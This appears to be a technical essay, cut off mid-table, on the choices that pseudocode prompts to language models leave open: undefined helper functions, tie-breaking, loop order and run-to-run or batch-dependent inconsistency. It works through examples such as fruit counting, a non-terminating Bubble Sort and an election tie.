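# Choices left open by pseudocode prompts: undefined helper functions, tie-breaking and implicit state

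## What a pseudocode prompt fixes and what it leaves to the model

Pseudocode describes a procedure using programming structures such as loops, conditions, named variables and function calls, but the individual steps can be written in mathematics or plain English. Programmers have used it for decades to explain algorithms to one another. A pseudocode prompt is an instruction to a language model, written in a code-like form that no interpreter could run as it stands. Given the prompt and some input, the model generates the text that the procedure would supposedly have produced.

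People write prompts in pseudocode because prose conveys structure badly. Erickson (2016), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of his course text on algorithms, points out that the shampoo instruction "Lather, rinse, repeat" doesn't specify what to repeat or when to stop. A loop with a stopping condition specifies both. Mishra, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting with Pseudo-Code Instructions*, tried pseudocode on language models, also hoping it would be less ambiguous. Dovdon (2026), in *PromptMN*, proposed a small prompt language, with keywords such as %if, %repeat and %method, that any sufficiently capable model is supposed to be able to run.

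A pseudocode prompt fixes mainly control flow: which steps there are, their order, the conditions under which they run, and how many times they repeat. It leaves much of what happens inside each step to the model.

### A standard for machines, relaxed for people

Donald Knuth's textbook *The Art of Computer Programming* lists definiteness as one of five features that an algorithm needs. This means the writer must specify the action of each step unambiguously for every case. Knuth's first example, Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor, begins by dividing m by n and taking the remainder. Everybody knows what that means for positive whole numbers, but there is no agreement about the remainder of −8 divided by −π, so Knuth checks that m and n are still positive whole numbers each time the step is reached. A writer can therefore meet the standard by ruling a case out as well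 as by defining it. Knuth also concedes that readers may misunderstand his algorithms because they are written in English, a problem that formal programming languages are designed to avoid.

Recipe instructions such as "Add a dash of salt" are imprecise because they leave open where the salt goes, but Knuth remarks that they are quite adequate for a trained chef. Textbook pseudocode also relies on a skilled reader. Erickson wants it to be clear enough for "any competent programmer", and the University of Waterloo's course handout *Pseudocode* advises students not to "belabour the obvious". Northeastern University's *Pseudocode Guide* is stricter and asks for the entire logic, so that translation into source code becomes rote. How much a writer can omit depends on who will carry out the steps. Erickson notes that a group of billionaires might accept as an algorithm a comedian's recipe for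 becoming a millionaire who never pays taxes, even though its first step is "Get a million dollars."

Human readers also ask about unclear instructions. In *On the success of ‘natural language programming’*, Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, describes a programmer who is asked for a daily average and checks whether the customer wants the mean or the median. Brooker thinks ambiguity does little harm while such a conversation continues, and he counts a developer's exchanges with a model as the same kind of conversation. That seems right for a developer who reads every answer, but it is less reassuring when one prompt runs over four thousand records overnight.

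### No interpreter stops at an undefined name

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In *Virtual Machinations*, Meijer describes the model as a function that maps the text so far to a probability distribution over the next token. The system selects a token, appends it, and applies the function again. On this description, a model given pseudocode "hallucinates the program that it executes one instruction at a time", as Meijer puts it, rather than stepping through a stored program.

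If a Python program calls `score` without defining it, the interpreter stops with an error that names the missing function. A model has no such check and still produces text, which usually looks like the output of a procedure that worked. Tang and Böhme (2025) point out in *Empirical Computation* that this leaves an engineer with no problem-specific program to analyse for correctness and "no certainty about how an input is interpreted".

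Dovdon concedes that PromptMN's current interpreter is probabilistic, and has so far offered demonstrations but no controlled benchmark. In one demonstration, four frontier models received a primality-testing routine with 23 as the input, and all four returned "true". This is weak evidence even for faithful execution, since a model can answer that 23 is prime without going through the loop. It reveals almost nothing about how models handle missing definitions, because the routine spells out every test it uses.

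### Three gaps in one line

Most pseudocode prompts contain something like this:

`best = the item in candidates with the highest score(item)`

Suppose the model must return the best of three candidates, all draft replies to a customer whose parcel is late. Draft A apologises warmly but gives no delivery date. Draft B gives the date in one curt sentence. Draft C apologises and gives a rough date.

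The line doesn't specify what `score` measures, which could be courtesy or usefulness, among other things. It also has no rule for ties, so the procedure could return the earlier or the later of two drafts with the same top mark. Nor does it specify whether a mark can change once given, so a model that has given draft A an 8 may treat that apology as a 7 after draft C. In ordinary code, a stored value stays the same until an instruction changes it, but a mark in generated text is only more text, which does little to stop the model from changing it. In Meijer's example, a weather tool reports 10000°F for Palo Alto, and the model silently replaces the figure with 100°F and continues.

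Each of these three points is a *gap*, a place where the prompt allows more than one action. A *reading* is a procedure that is consistent with the prompt and fills every gap. One reading is "Mark each draft for courtesy, never change a mark, and on equal marks return the earlier draft." Replacing courtesy with usefulness gives another reading.

An *intended freedom* is a choice that the writer leaves open because any outcome will do. Erickson gives an example in the procedure that assigns new doctors to hospitals. In each round, "an arbitrary unassigned hospital" makes an offer to the doctor it likes best among those who have not yet turned it down, and each doctor holds on to the best offer so far. An assignment is stable if no doctor and hospital would both rather have each other than what they got. A proof shows that a hospital only loses doctors whom no stable assignment could have given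 it, so every order of offers ends in the same assignment. The chapter also assumes that no ranking contains a tie, which avoids the need for a tie-breaking rule by excluding the inputs that would require one, as Knuth did with the odd remainders.

The freedom can also change the result. Dovdon's prompt for one move of the game Snake puts new food "in a random empty cell", and presumably any empty cell is fine. The same prompt has the snake grow by one segment without specifying at which end. The writer may have left this open on purpose or by oversight, and the wording, which is all the model receives, doesn't show which.

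An *execution error* is a departure from every reading of the prompt, so a run that follows an unintended reading hasn't made one. When Tang and Böhme asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, to sort lists of numbers in ascending order, it sometimes added numbers that were not in the list or dropped some that were, which no reading of "sort" permits. One can separately measure how often models make such errors when they simulate fully specified code. A more capable model may make fewer of them, but it can't recover a preference that the writer never expressed.

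### How many readings

If a prompt has k independent gaps, and the first can be filled in n₁ ways, the second in n₂ and so on, the prompt has up to n₁ × n₂ × … × nₖ readings. With two ways to fill each of the three gaps above, there are up to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 readings. Ten such gaps allow up to 1,024. The count is an upper limit because filling one gap can make another irrelevant. For example, if `score` means "position in a strict ranking", no two drafts can tie, so the missing tie-breaking rule doesn't matter.

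On any particular input many of the readings agree. Here are some invented marks for the three drafts, as first given and as revised after all three are on the page:

| Draft | Courtesy, first marks | Courtesy, revised | Usefulness, first marks | Usefulness, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 |

All four usefulness readings return draft B, however they handle ties and revisions. Among the courtesy readings, the two that revise marks return C. The two that keep the first marks have a tie between A and C, so one returns A and the other C. In total, four readings return B, three return C and one returns A. If draft B had been the most courteous as well as the most useful, all eight would have returned it and the prompt would have looked exact. A few successful trials are therefore poor evidence that a prompt has no gaps.

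### Output as a mixture of readings

These pieces fit into one idealised formula:

P(output | prompt, input) = Σᵣ P(r | prompt, input) × P(output | r, input)

The sum runs over all readings r. The first factor is the probability that the model follows reading r on this input, and the second is the probability that a run following r ends in the given output. If there are no execution errors and the procedure has no random step, the second factor is either 1 or 0.

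Suppose a model interprets `score` as courtesy in 90% of runs, returns the earlier of two tied drafts in 80%, and keeps its first marks in 70%, each independently of the others. It then returns draft A with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504, draft C in the rest of the courtesy runs (0.396), and draft B with probability 0.1. Now suppose 5% of runs under every reading make an error and return one of the other two drafts at random. The probabilities become about 0.491 for A, 0.391 for C and 0.118 for B. If the writer meant courtesy, first marks and the earlier draft, the right answer was A, so slightly more than half of all runs return the wrong draft even though 95% carry out their procedure correctly.

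The real weights can be much more lopsided than these. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports what models do with short Python exercises, like those in *MBPP*, when part of the task is left out. Inconsistency between programs rose by a factor of 2.79 on average, but on between 50.3% and 73.0% of the underspecified tasks, depending on the benchmark and the model, all ten programs that a model wrote were indistinguishable in behaviour. Writing code is different from acting out pseudocode, but the same pattern probably applies to P(r | prompt, input), where one reading can take nearly all the probability. Repeated runs then agree even though the prompt doesn't specify which reading to use.

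How a gap in a prompt gets filled depends on the model as well as the prompt. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) describes an experiment with 60 plausible requirements across three tasks, in which researchers left some requirements out of the prompt and checked whether the output met them anyway. Models could often guess the missing requirements, but they did so inconsistently, and behaviour on the unstated requirements was more likely to get worse after a model update. Even if one version of a model happens to fill a gap as the writer wished, the next version may fill it differently.

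The idea behind the formula predates this work. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, wrote that GPT-3's output resembles the work of "a superposition of authors" more than that of a single author. They meant that the model's distribution covers the ways any person could continue the text, so an ambiguous prompt may get continuations that contradict each other. They gave no formula, but they advised making a prompt inconsistent with unwanted continuations as well as consistent with the wanted one, which amounts to advice about weights.

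Reynolds and McDonell's example is the instruction "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence. The most common failure was a second French sentence, as if the passage continued. A line break made this rarer, as did the wording "this French sentence" and quotation marks. Labels worked best, with "French:" before the source and "English:" before the empty space, since hardly anything except a translation can follow. On a standard test set, the Curie version of GPT-3 scored 33.3 BLEU (a measure of word overlap with reference translations) with the labelled format and 18.7 with the format that OpenAI had used. Reynolds and McDonell noticed that in many of the failures under OpenAI's format, the model had not attempted a translation. That suggests that much of the gain came from making the task clear, though they did not analyse how the scores were distributed. GPT-3 also lacked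 the later training that makes models follow instructions, so the French failure is now uncommon.

### Runs that follow no reading

The formula assumes that the model settles on one reading per run and keeps to it. Token-by-token generation does not guarantee this. The model does not draw an r at the start, and it has to interpret `score` again for every draft, so it may read it differently each time.

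Suppose the model gives draft A an 8 for courtesy, then gives draft B, which contains the delivery date, a 9 for usefulness, then gives draft C an 8 for courtesy. It returns B. Each mark is defensible by itself, but no single reading of the prompt produces all three, so the run is an execution error by the definition above. Checking the marks one at a time would not reveal the error, and anyone who saw only the answer would assume the model had marked every draft for usefulness.

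If `score` has two possible meanings and is called once for each of m candidates, there are 2ᵐ ways to assign meanings to the calls, and only two of them keep one meaning throughout. Six of the eight patterns are mixed for three drafts, and 1,048,574 of the 1,048,576 are mixed for twenty. The patterns are far from equally likely. Reynolds and McDonell observe that a prompt with many instances of one function makes another instance the likely continuation, and a column of courtesy marks ought to have a similar effect on the next mark. They also warn that whenever a model adds to its own prompt "there is a risk of derailment from the intended task".

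Counting every mixed pattern as a further r could repair the formula. But the number of terms in the sum would then grow exponentially with the length of the list, and nearly all of them would be procedures that no writer would think to ask for.

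## Helper functions that are named but never defined

The `score` function in the line about the three drafts is an *undefined helper*, a function that the pseudocode calls by name but never defines. Writers tend to leave helpers undefined at steps that need judgement, because judgement is harder to write out than a loop or a sum. A single undefined helper can change a program's result even when every other line is exact.

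### One pepper, two answers

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Code*, work through a question from a test of object counting. Somebody has an orange, a violin, two peaches, an apple, a pepper and three plums, and wants to know how many fruits that makes. The model turns the question into a program whose core amounts to this:

```
num_fruits = 0
for each object in the list:
    if is_fruit(object):
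        add its quantity to num_fruits
```

Python can do the counting, but `is_fruit` is undefined, so in this method a language model supplies the value of each call. The answer in the paper is 7.

| Object | Quantity | Counted by a cook | Counted by a botanist |
|---|---|---|---|
| orange | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| violin | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| peach | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| apple | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| pepper | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| plum | 3 | 3 | 3 |
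| **Total** | | **7** | **8** |

Cooks treat a pepper as a vegetable, but botanists define a fruit as, roughly, the part of a plant that grows from the flower and holds the seeds. Under that definition the pepper is a fruit, and the answer becomes 8 with the code unchanged. Neither answer involves an execution error, but counting the violin would be one.

Li and colleagues mention "which foods are fruits?" as a rule that is hard to write in code but easy for a language model to express. That seems right for the violin and the plums. A model also answers easily for the pepper, but that answer involves an unstated choice between the culinary and botanical meanings of "fruit". The program should presumably return 7 for a puzzle about somebody's belongings, but the same program should return 8 in a biology exercise.

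### What one call leaves open

A call such as `is_relevant(x)` leaves open more than the meaning of "relevant". Suppose x is a published study and the prompt should keep the relevant studies. Researchers who write literature reviews call this step screening, and their protocols show how much a writer has to decide. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) describes the screening of 1,131 records for a review of what gaze means in human social interaction. Two human workflows and seven language model runs each screened every record.

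A reader can't work out the criteria for relevance from the name `is_relevant`. Figalová and colleagues exclude studies that track eye movements throughout but don't examine their social meaning. They also exclude studies that focus mainly on clinical or developmental populations, but they keep studies of robots and avatars that examine how people interpret the gaze.

The call also doesn't specify what evidence the helper may use. In this review, the models received an identifier, a title and an abstract for each record. Their training data may also have included the full papers, but Figalová and colleagues couldn't check this. If a prompt passes only a title to `is_relevant`, the model might base its judgment on the title or on whatever it retained about the study from training.

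Even with a criterion and some evidence, a yes-or-no answer needs a cut-off. In the screening tool in *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026), the model gives each record a probability of inclusion, and a person then sets the cut-off. If five records get 0.95, 0.70, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.05, a cut-off of 0.5 keeps two of them and a cut-off of 0.25 keeps four. A reviewer who can't recover a study after excluding it will want the lower cut-off. An undefined `is_relevant` also implies a cut-off, but the prompt doesn't specify it.

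An undefined helper also leaves open which values it may return. Figalová and colleagues allowed four: include, unclear, exclude, and exclude but use for a citation search. They kept every "unclear" record for the next stage. A plain `if is_relevant(x)` has no branch for doubtful cases, so the model must either force them into yes or no, or return "unsure" and improvise what the condition does with it. Following Python's rules wouldn't help, because Python treats any non-empty text as true, so both "unsure" and "no" would count as yes.

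The form of the returned value can also matter. Another program in *Chain of Code* counts the countries somebody has visited. It calls `get_country(place)` for each place and collects the results in a set, which keeps one copy of each distinct value. If the helper returns "UK" for London and "United Kingdom" for Dover, the set contains both and the count is one too high. If it returns "Scotland" for Edinburgh, whether the count is wrong depends on what the writer means by a country.

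Finally, the helper may judge x alone or against the other items. Among thirty weak studies, the least weak can look relevant. `is_relevant(x)` takes only x, which suggests that nothing else should affect the result, but a model given the whole list also has the other studies in its input. With two options for each of the five points (criterion, evidence, threshold, return values and comparison), one helper allows up to 2⁵ = 32 readings.

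### How much the name decides

When a helper function isn't defined, the model has to rely on its name and the surrounding text. Mishra and colleagues relied on this in 2023 when they rewrote 132 language tasks as Python-like pseudocode prompts, in which they describe the sub-task functions as "usually not defined". Their example calls `sentiment_is_positive(sentence)` and returns "positive" if the result is true and "negative" otherwise. A neutral sentence is therefore labelled "negative" unless the model interprets "positive" to include it.

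Where a function name didn't seem informative enough, Mishra and colleagues added a comment or a further sub-function. For one question-answering task, the function definition was a single call, `get_answer_from_passage(passage, question)`, which adds nothing to the English instruction. Pseudocode did not beat plain English on question answering with the BLOOM models, and the researchers noticed that most of their pseudocode for those tasks was no more detailed than the English.

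These results come from older models, CodeGen and BLOOM, which had 2 to 7 billion parameters and no training on instructions of this kind. One comparison from the study is still relevant to names. It uses ROUGE-L, which measures how far an output shares a sequence of words with a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Over all tasks, the 6-billion-parameter CodeGen model scored 0.354 with the full pseudocode and 0.335 without its comments and docstrings (the plain-English descriptions inside a function). Removing these explanations lowered the score only slightly, so names and structure probably conveyed much of the meaning.

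The other comparison used prompts with two worked examples and no instructions. The same model scored 0.275 when the examples called a function with a descriptive name and 0.239 when they called it "func". The larger BLOOM model went from 0.250 to 0.232. But the function stood for the whole task, so the result is only indirect evidence about helper names. Higher scores also don't show that the models read the prompt the same way each time. A prompt can raise the average match with the reference answers while a model still treats neutral sentences as positive in one run and negative in another. Mishra and colleagues always took the most probable next token, which helped reproducibility but prevented them from observing variation between runs.

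More recent experiments change the names in working code without changing its behaviour. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, replaced the names in programs with neutral placeholders such as func0 and var1, or with names from an unrelated program. The models then had to choose between a description of the actual program and a description of the unrelated one. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 98.98% of the time with either the original names or the placeholders, but only 76.11% of the time with the borrowed names. Since the placeholders did not reduce accuracy, the extra errors must have come from what the borrowed names suggested. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 92.84% to 52.39%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

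Another of Shen and colleagues' tests is closer to the case of undefined helpers, because it involves functions and variables that a snippet uses without defining. They removed the original names from the lines that used them and kept each name only in a line at the top. Accuracy in matching code to descriptions fell by a further 2 to 4 points in all four models. The added lines may have caused some of that drop, although the comparison version also contained extra code to account for this.

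*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) reports less consistent results. Models had to predict the output of programs, a task in which names shouldn't matter. Some programs had misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers up. Qwen3-Coder fell from 92.6% to 83.7% on one set of programs, while GPT-4o barely changed on another, from 82.9% to 82.3%. Llama 4 Maverick did slightly better with neutral placeholders than with the original names on the first set, but small differences there mean little because the set had only 37 programs and each one accounts for 2.7 points.

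Names also matter less when the rest of the text determines the answer. Shen and colleagues asked three models for the type of a variable in 317 cases where the nearby code determined it. Renaming the variable changed accuracy by −3.2 to +2.2 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

In these experiments, the models could have used the code to correct a bad name. An undefined helper has no code to check, so `is_relevant`, `mentions_topic` and `is_worth_reading` will probably select different studies from the same list. A writer who adds a definition should also change the helper's name if the two contradict each other.

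### When the same argument gets a different value

A mathematical function always returns the same value for the same argument, and pseudocode usually relies on this without mentioning it. Suppose a prompt calls `is_relevant` on a set of studies to report how many pass, then calls it again to list them. The count and the list agree if the helper behaves like a function, but a model that evaluates each study from scratch at every call may report seven studies and list eight.

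If a model answers yes for an item in a proportion p of runs, two independent runs give different answers for that item with probability 2p(1 − p). This probability is 0.5 when p = 0.5. It is still 0.18 when p = 0.9, so even a fairly settled answer differs in almost one pair of runs in five.

The simplest check is to run the same prompt twice. Figalová and colleagues did this with GPT-5.4, using the same files of about 100 records each and the default settings of the web interface. The two runs differed on 94 of the 1,131 records (8.3%). Both found nearly the same share of the studies that later proved eligible, but 29 eligible studies were kept in only one run. The runs differed even though the prompt defined the helper, using the rules of a screening manual that the team had refined after a trial.

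Much of this kind of variation comes from sampling. It depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At temperature 0 the system is supposed to take the most probable token every time, and results can then be highly stable. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical scores to 94% of items over three runs. Agreement is often lower at higher temperatures. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) reports five rounds of labelling for distorted patterns of thought, using two models that are now old. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, ranged from about 0.78 for GPT-4 at temperature 0.5 to just over 0.5 for GPT-4o at 0.7.

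Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers either. In *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), three models each sorted Germans' written survey answers into categories twice at that setting. Only one produced the same output both times, although the other two came close. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) adds that repeating a prompt tests only one kind of consistency. Another kind is whether the answer stays the same when the prompt is reworded, and temperature 0 doesn't ensure that.

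Stability also doesn't show that the helper follows the reading the writer wanted. The Claude judge that gave such consistent results agreed only moderately with a second model judging the same material. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that grade essays, reports that most of its judges needed only one run for reliable scores. But each judge was too harsh or too lenient to a different degree, so averaging more runs made its scores more precise without correcting the bias.

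### The effect of the other items

To save money, people often put many items into one prompt and ask for a verdict on each. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) measured how this affects the verdicts. In one example, human graders had marked a student's answer to a science question correct. Qwen3-4B also marked it correct when it was the only answer in the prompt, but partly correct in two random batches of 25 answers and correct again in a third. The model gave each verdict with a probability of at least 0.85, so its confidence didn't show that the verdict could change with the batch.

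They used 2,000 items for each of three tasks: judging whether online comments are harmful, grading short answers, and giving reviews one to five stars. Five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged every item alone and in three random divisions into batches of 25. On the first two tasks, the share of yes-or-no decisions that changed depended on what differed between the two runs:

| Difference between the runs | Decisions that changed |
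|---|---|
| Numerical noise only | 0.5–2.1% |
| Renamed item labels or a reworded instruction, whichever changed more | 4.2–8.4% |
| A new random division into batches | 11–22% |
| The item alone, then in a random batch | 11–20% |

The comparison in the second row makes the result convincing because it shows that batching has a larger effect than an arbitrary change to the prompt would. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6% to 15% of their decisions when the batches changed.

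This happens because, by the time the model writes the twelfth verdict, its input includes the other 24 items and the eleven verdicts it has already written. Xie and Alanwar stopped the model just before a verdict and swapped in material from another batch. Replacing the earlier verdicts changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and replacing the neighbouring texts changed 9% to 26%. Even a majority vote over fifteen random batches differed from the verdict on the item alone in 8.4% to 17.8% of cases, so running more batches won't recover what the model would have decided about x by itself.

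A small influence on the model's underlying score can change many decisions. Suppose each item has a hidden score, the model outputs yes when the score is above a cut-off, and half the items lie above it. In Xie and Alanwar's model, if the surrounding context accounts for a share D of the variance in these scores, two random contexts lead to different decisions for a proportion arccos(1 − D)/π of the items. This proportion is 14.4% when D = 0.10 and 4.5% when D = 0.01, so reducing context's share of the variance by nine-tenths would still leave almost a third of the changed decisions.

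Accuracy figures can hide changes in individual decisions. If two runs each get 20 items out of 100 wrong, anywhere from 0 to 40 decisions may have changed, depending on how many mistakes the runs share. Batching barely affected how well the five models separated items with different human labels, even on the tasks where at least 10% of decisions changed.

*Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) found the same thing for a helper much like `is_relevant`. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini decided whether to include studies in five reviews, 6,642 decisions for each model, first with one study per prompt and then with twenty. Depending on the review, 5.6% to 26.7% of Llama's decisions changed, as did 1.3% to 14.0% of GPT-5-mini's. In one review, Llama's overall score on a measure that heavily penalises missed studies improved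 from 0.37 to 0.46, even though 85 of its decisions became wrong and only 29 became right.

Batching made Llama include 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points more studies in the four reviews where under 20% belonged, and 25.3 points fewer in the fifth review, where 53% belonged. Hida and colleagues suggest that the model may drift towards including a middling share of each batch. If so, it would be judging each study's relevance partly against the others in its batch, which the bare call doesn't rule out. But only one review was nearly balanced, each condition ran once with a single arrangement of batches, and the design can't identify the cause.

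Very large batches may do more damage. When Figalová and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 all 1,131 records at once, it kept 66.8% of the studies known to be eligible, compared with 82.6% when it received the records in files of about 100. They didn't design the comparison to isolate batch size, so the gap may have other causes.

### When ordinary understanding is enough

Some writers leave helpers undefined on purpose. *Unlocking the Power of AI Driven Development with SudoLang* (Elliott, 2024) presents a pseudocode language for prompts and treats the model's ability to fill in functions as one of the language's main strengths. Elliott often starts a program with `welcome()` and never defines it, because the model usually does something suitable. He says this arguably gives SudoLang "the largest standard library" of any programming language, since the model can supply almost any function from its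 name.

Elliott's examples differ in how much they leave to chance. `area(shape)` is safe if the shape's dimensions are given, because geometry determines the answer. `welcome()` deliberately leaves the wording open, since any friendly opening will do. `sort(list)` followed by "take three" is riskier because different sorting criteria can return different items. Elliott says the model will infer a criterion, perhaps alphabetical order, but the writer can specify one.

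A better argument than convenience for leaving a helper function undefined is that a short definition may be worse than none. Defining a fruit as "a sweet plant food that people eat raw" excludes lemons, while the botanical definition includes cucumbers and grains of wheat. Most people sort apples from violins correctly without either definition, and so does a model that has learned how people use the word "fruit". Li and colleagues make a similar point about sarcasm, where they think edge cases would prevent anyone from writing the rule in code.

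The argument holds where nearly all the inputs are clear cases and the writer means what most people mean. In Xie and Alanwar's star ratings, for example, the models gave 16% to 21% of reviews a different number of stars when the batches changed, but only 2.9% to 3.9% crossed the line between three stars and four. A helper that checks whether a review is favourable can therefore be fairly dependable without a definition, but one that returns the exact rating is much less dependable.

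Ordinary understanding doesn't settle borderline cases. People sometimes count peppers as fruit and sometimes don't. A model that has learned the language well has learned both uses, and a bare list of objects gives little indication of which is meant. People have the same difficulty. In the gaze review, the lead researcher and four trained assistants worked from the same manual but agreed on only 72.8% of the records, a lower rate of agreement than between the two GPT-5.4 runs.

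How much this matters depends on the share of borderline items. Suppose that out of 1,000 items, 950 are clear and their answers change between runs 0.5% of the time, while 50 are borderline and get a yes in half of all runs. Between two runs, the answers will change for about 5 clear items and 25 borderline ones, or roughly 3% overall. If 300 items are borderline instead, about 150 of those answers will change, so the same helper with the same model goes from tolerable to useless because the input is different.

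A definition won't make hard cases easy. Even with the manual in the gaze review, 94 records still changed between identical runs. But a definition can settle the choices that belong to the writer. The writer needs only four or five words to say whether peppers count as fruit, and can still let the model classify the apples and the violin.

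## Comparison rules, ties and the order in which items are taken

Defining a helper function determines which values a procedure compares, but not how it compares them or which one it looks at first. Suppose the writer of the prompt about late parcels defines `score` as courtesy and tells the model never to change a mark. Drafts A and C still both have a mark of 8, so the prompt doesn't specify which to return.

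### Four different omissions

Writers leave out four things at this point, and they are easy to confuse:

| What the prompt omits | Example of the wording | Possible readings | Input that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a comparison includes equality | "keep marks between 5 and 8" | The limits count, or they don't | A mark of 8 |
| What to do with equal items | "return the draft with the highest mark" | The earlier draft, or the later one | Marks of 8, 5 and 8 |
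| The order in which a loop visits items | "for each applicant, give out a place if one is left" | Order of the list, or of the alphabet | Two applicants and one place |
| The sort key and its direction | "sort the tickets by priority" | As numbers or as text, lowest or highest first | Priorities 9 and 10 |

The last row contains two choices. The first is whether to compare values as text or as numbers, since text is compared character by character, which puts "10" before "9". The second is the sort direction, which depends on the office, since priority 1 is the most urgent in some and the least urgent in others.

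The omissions also interact. Here is one way to find the best draft:

```
best = the first draft
for each remaining draft:
    if its mark > the mark of best:
        best = this draft
```

If drafts A, B and C have marks of 8, 5 and 8, the loop returns A, because C's mark is not greater than A's. With `>=` in place of `>`, it returns C. If the loop runs from C to A instead, it returns C with `>` and A with `>=`. The comparison operator and the visiting order together decide the tie, even if the writer never thought about ties.

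A *total order* is a ranking rule that puts one of any two different items before the other. It must also be transitive, meaning that if x comes before y and y before z, then x comes before z. Courtesy marks don't give a total order of the drafts, because A and C share a mark. When a ranking contains groups of g₁, g₂, … tied items, g₁! × g₂! × … total orders agree with it. For example, ten drafts with four marks of 8, three marks of 7 and no other repeats can be sorted by mark in 4! × 3! = 144 different orders.

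A *stable sort* keeps tied items in their input order. "Sort by mark" then has only one possible result for a given input, but that result depends on the input order, which may only reflect how somebody exported a file.

### A Bubble Sort that never stops

Bubble Sort goes through a list repeatedly, comparing neighbours and swapping any pair in the wrong order, until a pass needs no swap. Jojic, Wang and Jojic (2023), in *GPT is becoming a Turing machine*, got GPT-3 models to carry it out by showing them one worked example, with the list and the counters written out after each step. Each comparison in the example tests whether the left value is less than the right one. If it is, the list stays the same. Otherwise, the two values swap, the count of swaps goes up by one, and a flag becomes true. If the flag is true at the end of a pass, another pass follows.

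This works for 2, 3, 1, 5, the list in the example. On the list [2, 2] it goes as follows:

| Pass | List before | Is 2 < 2? | List after | Swaps so far | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [2, 2] | No | [2, 2] | 1 | true |
| 2 | [2, 2] | No | [2, 2] | 2 | true |
| 3 | [2, 2] | No | [2, 2] | 3 | true |

The list was in order from the start, but the flag is true after every pass, so the procedure never stops. The number of swaps, which the models had to give as their answer in the tests, should be 0 but grows without limit. Any list with a repeated value has the same problem, because sorting brings the equal values next to each other. Jojic and colleagues mention that the prompt can also sort characters alphabetically, so the word "letter" would cause it too.

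Jojic and colleagues don't discuss repeated values. Their Bubble Sort test set had 100 sequences of five non-repeating digits, and with one version of the prompt the model got the number of swaps right on all of them. They do mention a possible endless loop in a prompt for logic puzzles. When that happened, the model ran out of tokens, and they used its answer after the fourth round.

It's debatable whether the Bubble Sort prompt leaves a gap here. Two is not less than two, and every "No" in the example leads to a swap, so the wording arguably requires swapping equal elements, even though that is a bad rule. On that view, a model that stopped after one pass over [2, 2] would have made an execution error despite returning the correct list. One could also argue that a single example without ties doesn't specify how to handle them, so leaving the pair alone is another possible reading.

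Replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to" removes the problem either way. The same paper also prints a Bubble Sort in ordinary Python, which swaps only when the left value is greater than the right, so it does not swap equal values. The two versions treat ties in opposite ways but make the same swaps on every list in the test set.

### A tie that decides an election

In an instant-runoff election, voters rank the candidates, and the count removes the weakest candidate until somebody has a majority. A prompt for the count might contain these lines:

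```
while no candidate has more than half of the ballots:
    remove the candidate with the fewest ballots
    pass each of those ballots to its next remaining choice
```

Suppose there are ten ballots:

| Number of ballots | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | either | either |
| 3 | B | A | C |
| 3 | C | B | A |

Nobody has the six ballots needed for a majority, and B and C tie for last place. If the count removes C, C's three ballots pass to B, who wins by 6 to 4. If it removes B, B's three ballots pass to A, who wins by 7 to 3. Both counts follow the prompt exactly and require no judgement, but they elect different people.

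Now suppose the last three voters had ranked C first, A second and B third. B and C still tie for last place, but A wins by 7 to 3 whichever is removed first. The missing rule no longer affects the winner, although it would still affect a report that listed the candidates in order of removal. How much a tie matters therefore depends on the input and on which part of the output the writer needs.

Some ties never affect the result. If the prompt returns the highest mark instead of the draft that earned it, the answer is 8 whether the mark comes from A or C. Equal numbers in a list of plain numbers are also interchangeable. If the prompt selects three drafts and their order doesn't matter, a tie between the first and second is harmless, but how a tie between the third and fourth is broken determines which one is selected. Leaving the harmless ties open is an intended freedom, like the order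 of hospital offers in Erickson's example.

A writer who doesn't mind which candidate is removed may still want each to have an equal chance of removal. "Remove one of them at random" is a stricter instruction than "remove either of them", which lets the model choose, and the model's choice may be far from random.

### Several correct searches of one graph

The order in which a loop visits items matters a lot in algorithms on graphs, which consist of nodes joined by edges. Depth-first search starts at one node, moves to an unvisited neighbour, then to an unvisited neighbour of that one, and goes back only when it finds none. It produces a list that gives each node's parent, the node from which the search reached it. The starting node counts as its own parent. Pseudocode for the search usually has a line such as "for each neighbour" but doesn't specify the order of the neighbours.

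Kujawa, Poole and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Multiple Correct Solutions*, give the example of a depth-first search starting at node 0 of a triangle with nodes 0, 1 and 2. Visiting node 1 first gives the parent list [0, 0, 1], and visiting node 2 first gives [0, 2, 0]. Both are correct, but [0, 0, 0] is wrong, because the search goes from whichever node it reaches first to the other before returning to 0.

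Kujawa and colleagues examined how varied the correct answers are for algorithms such as Bellman-Ford, which finds the shortest route from a starting node to every other node and has several correct answers when two routes are equally short. For 32 random graphs of each size, they ran the algorithms 20 times per graph with random tie-breaking and recorded how often each node was the parent of each other node. They then drew five complete answers for each graph from these frequencies.

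| Nodes in the graph | Share of distinct answers among the five |
|---|---|
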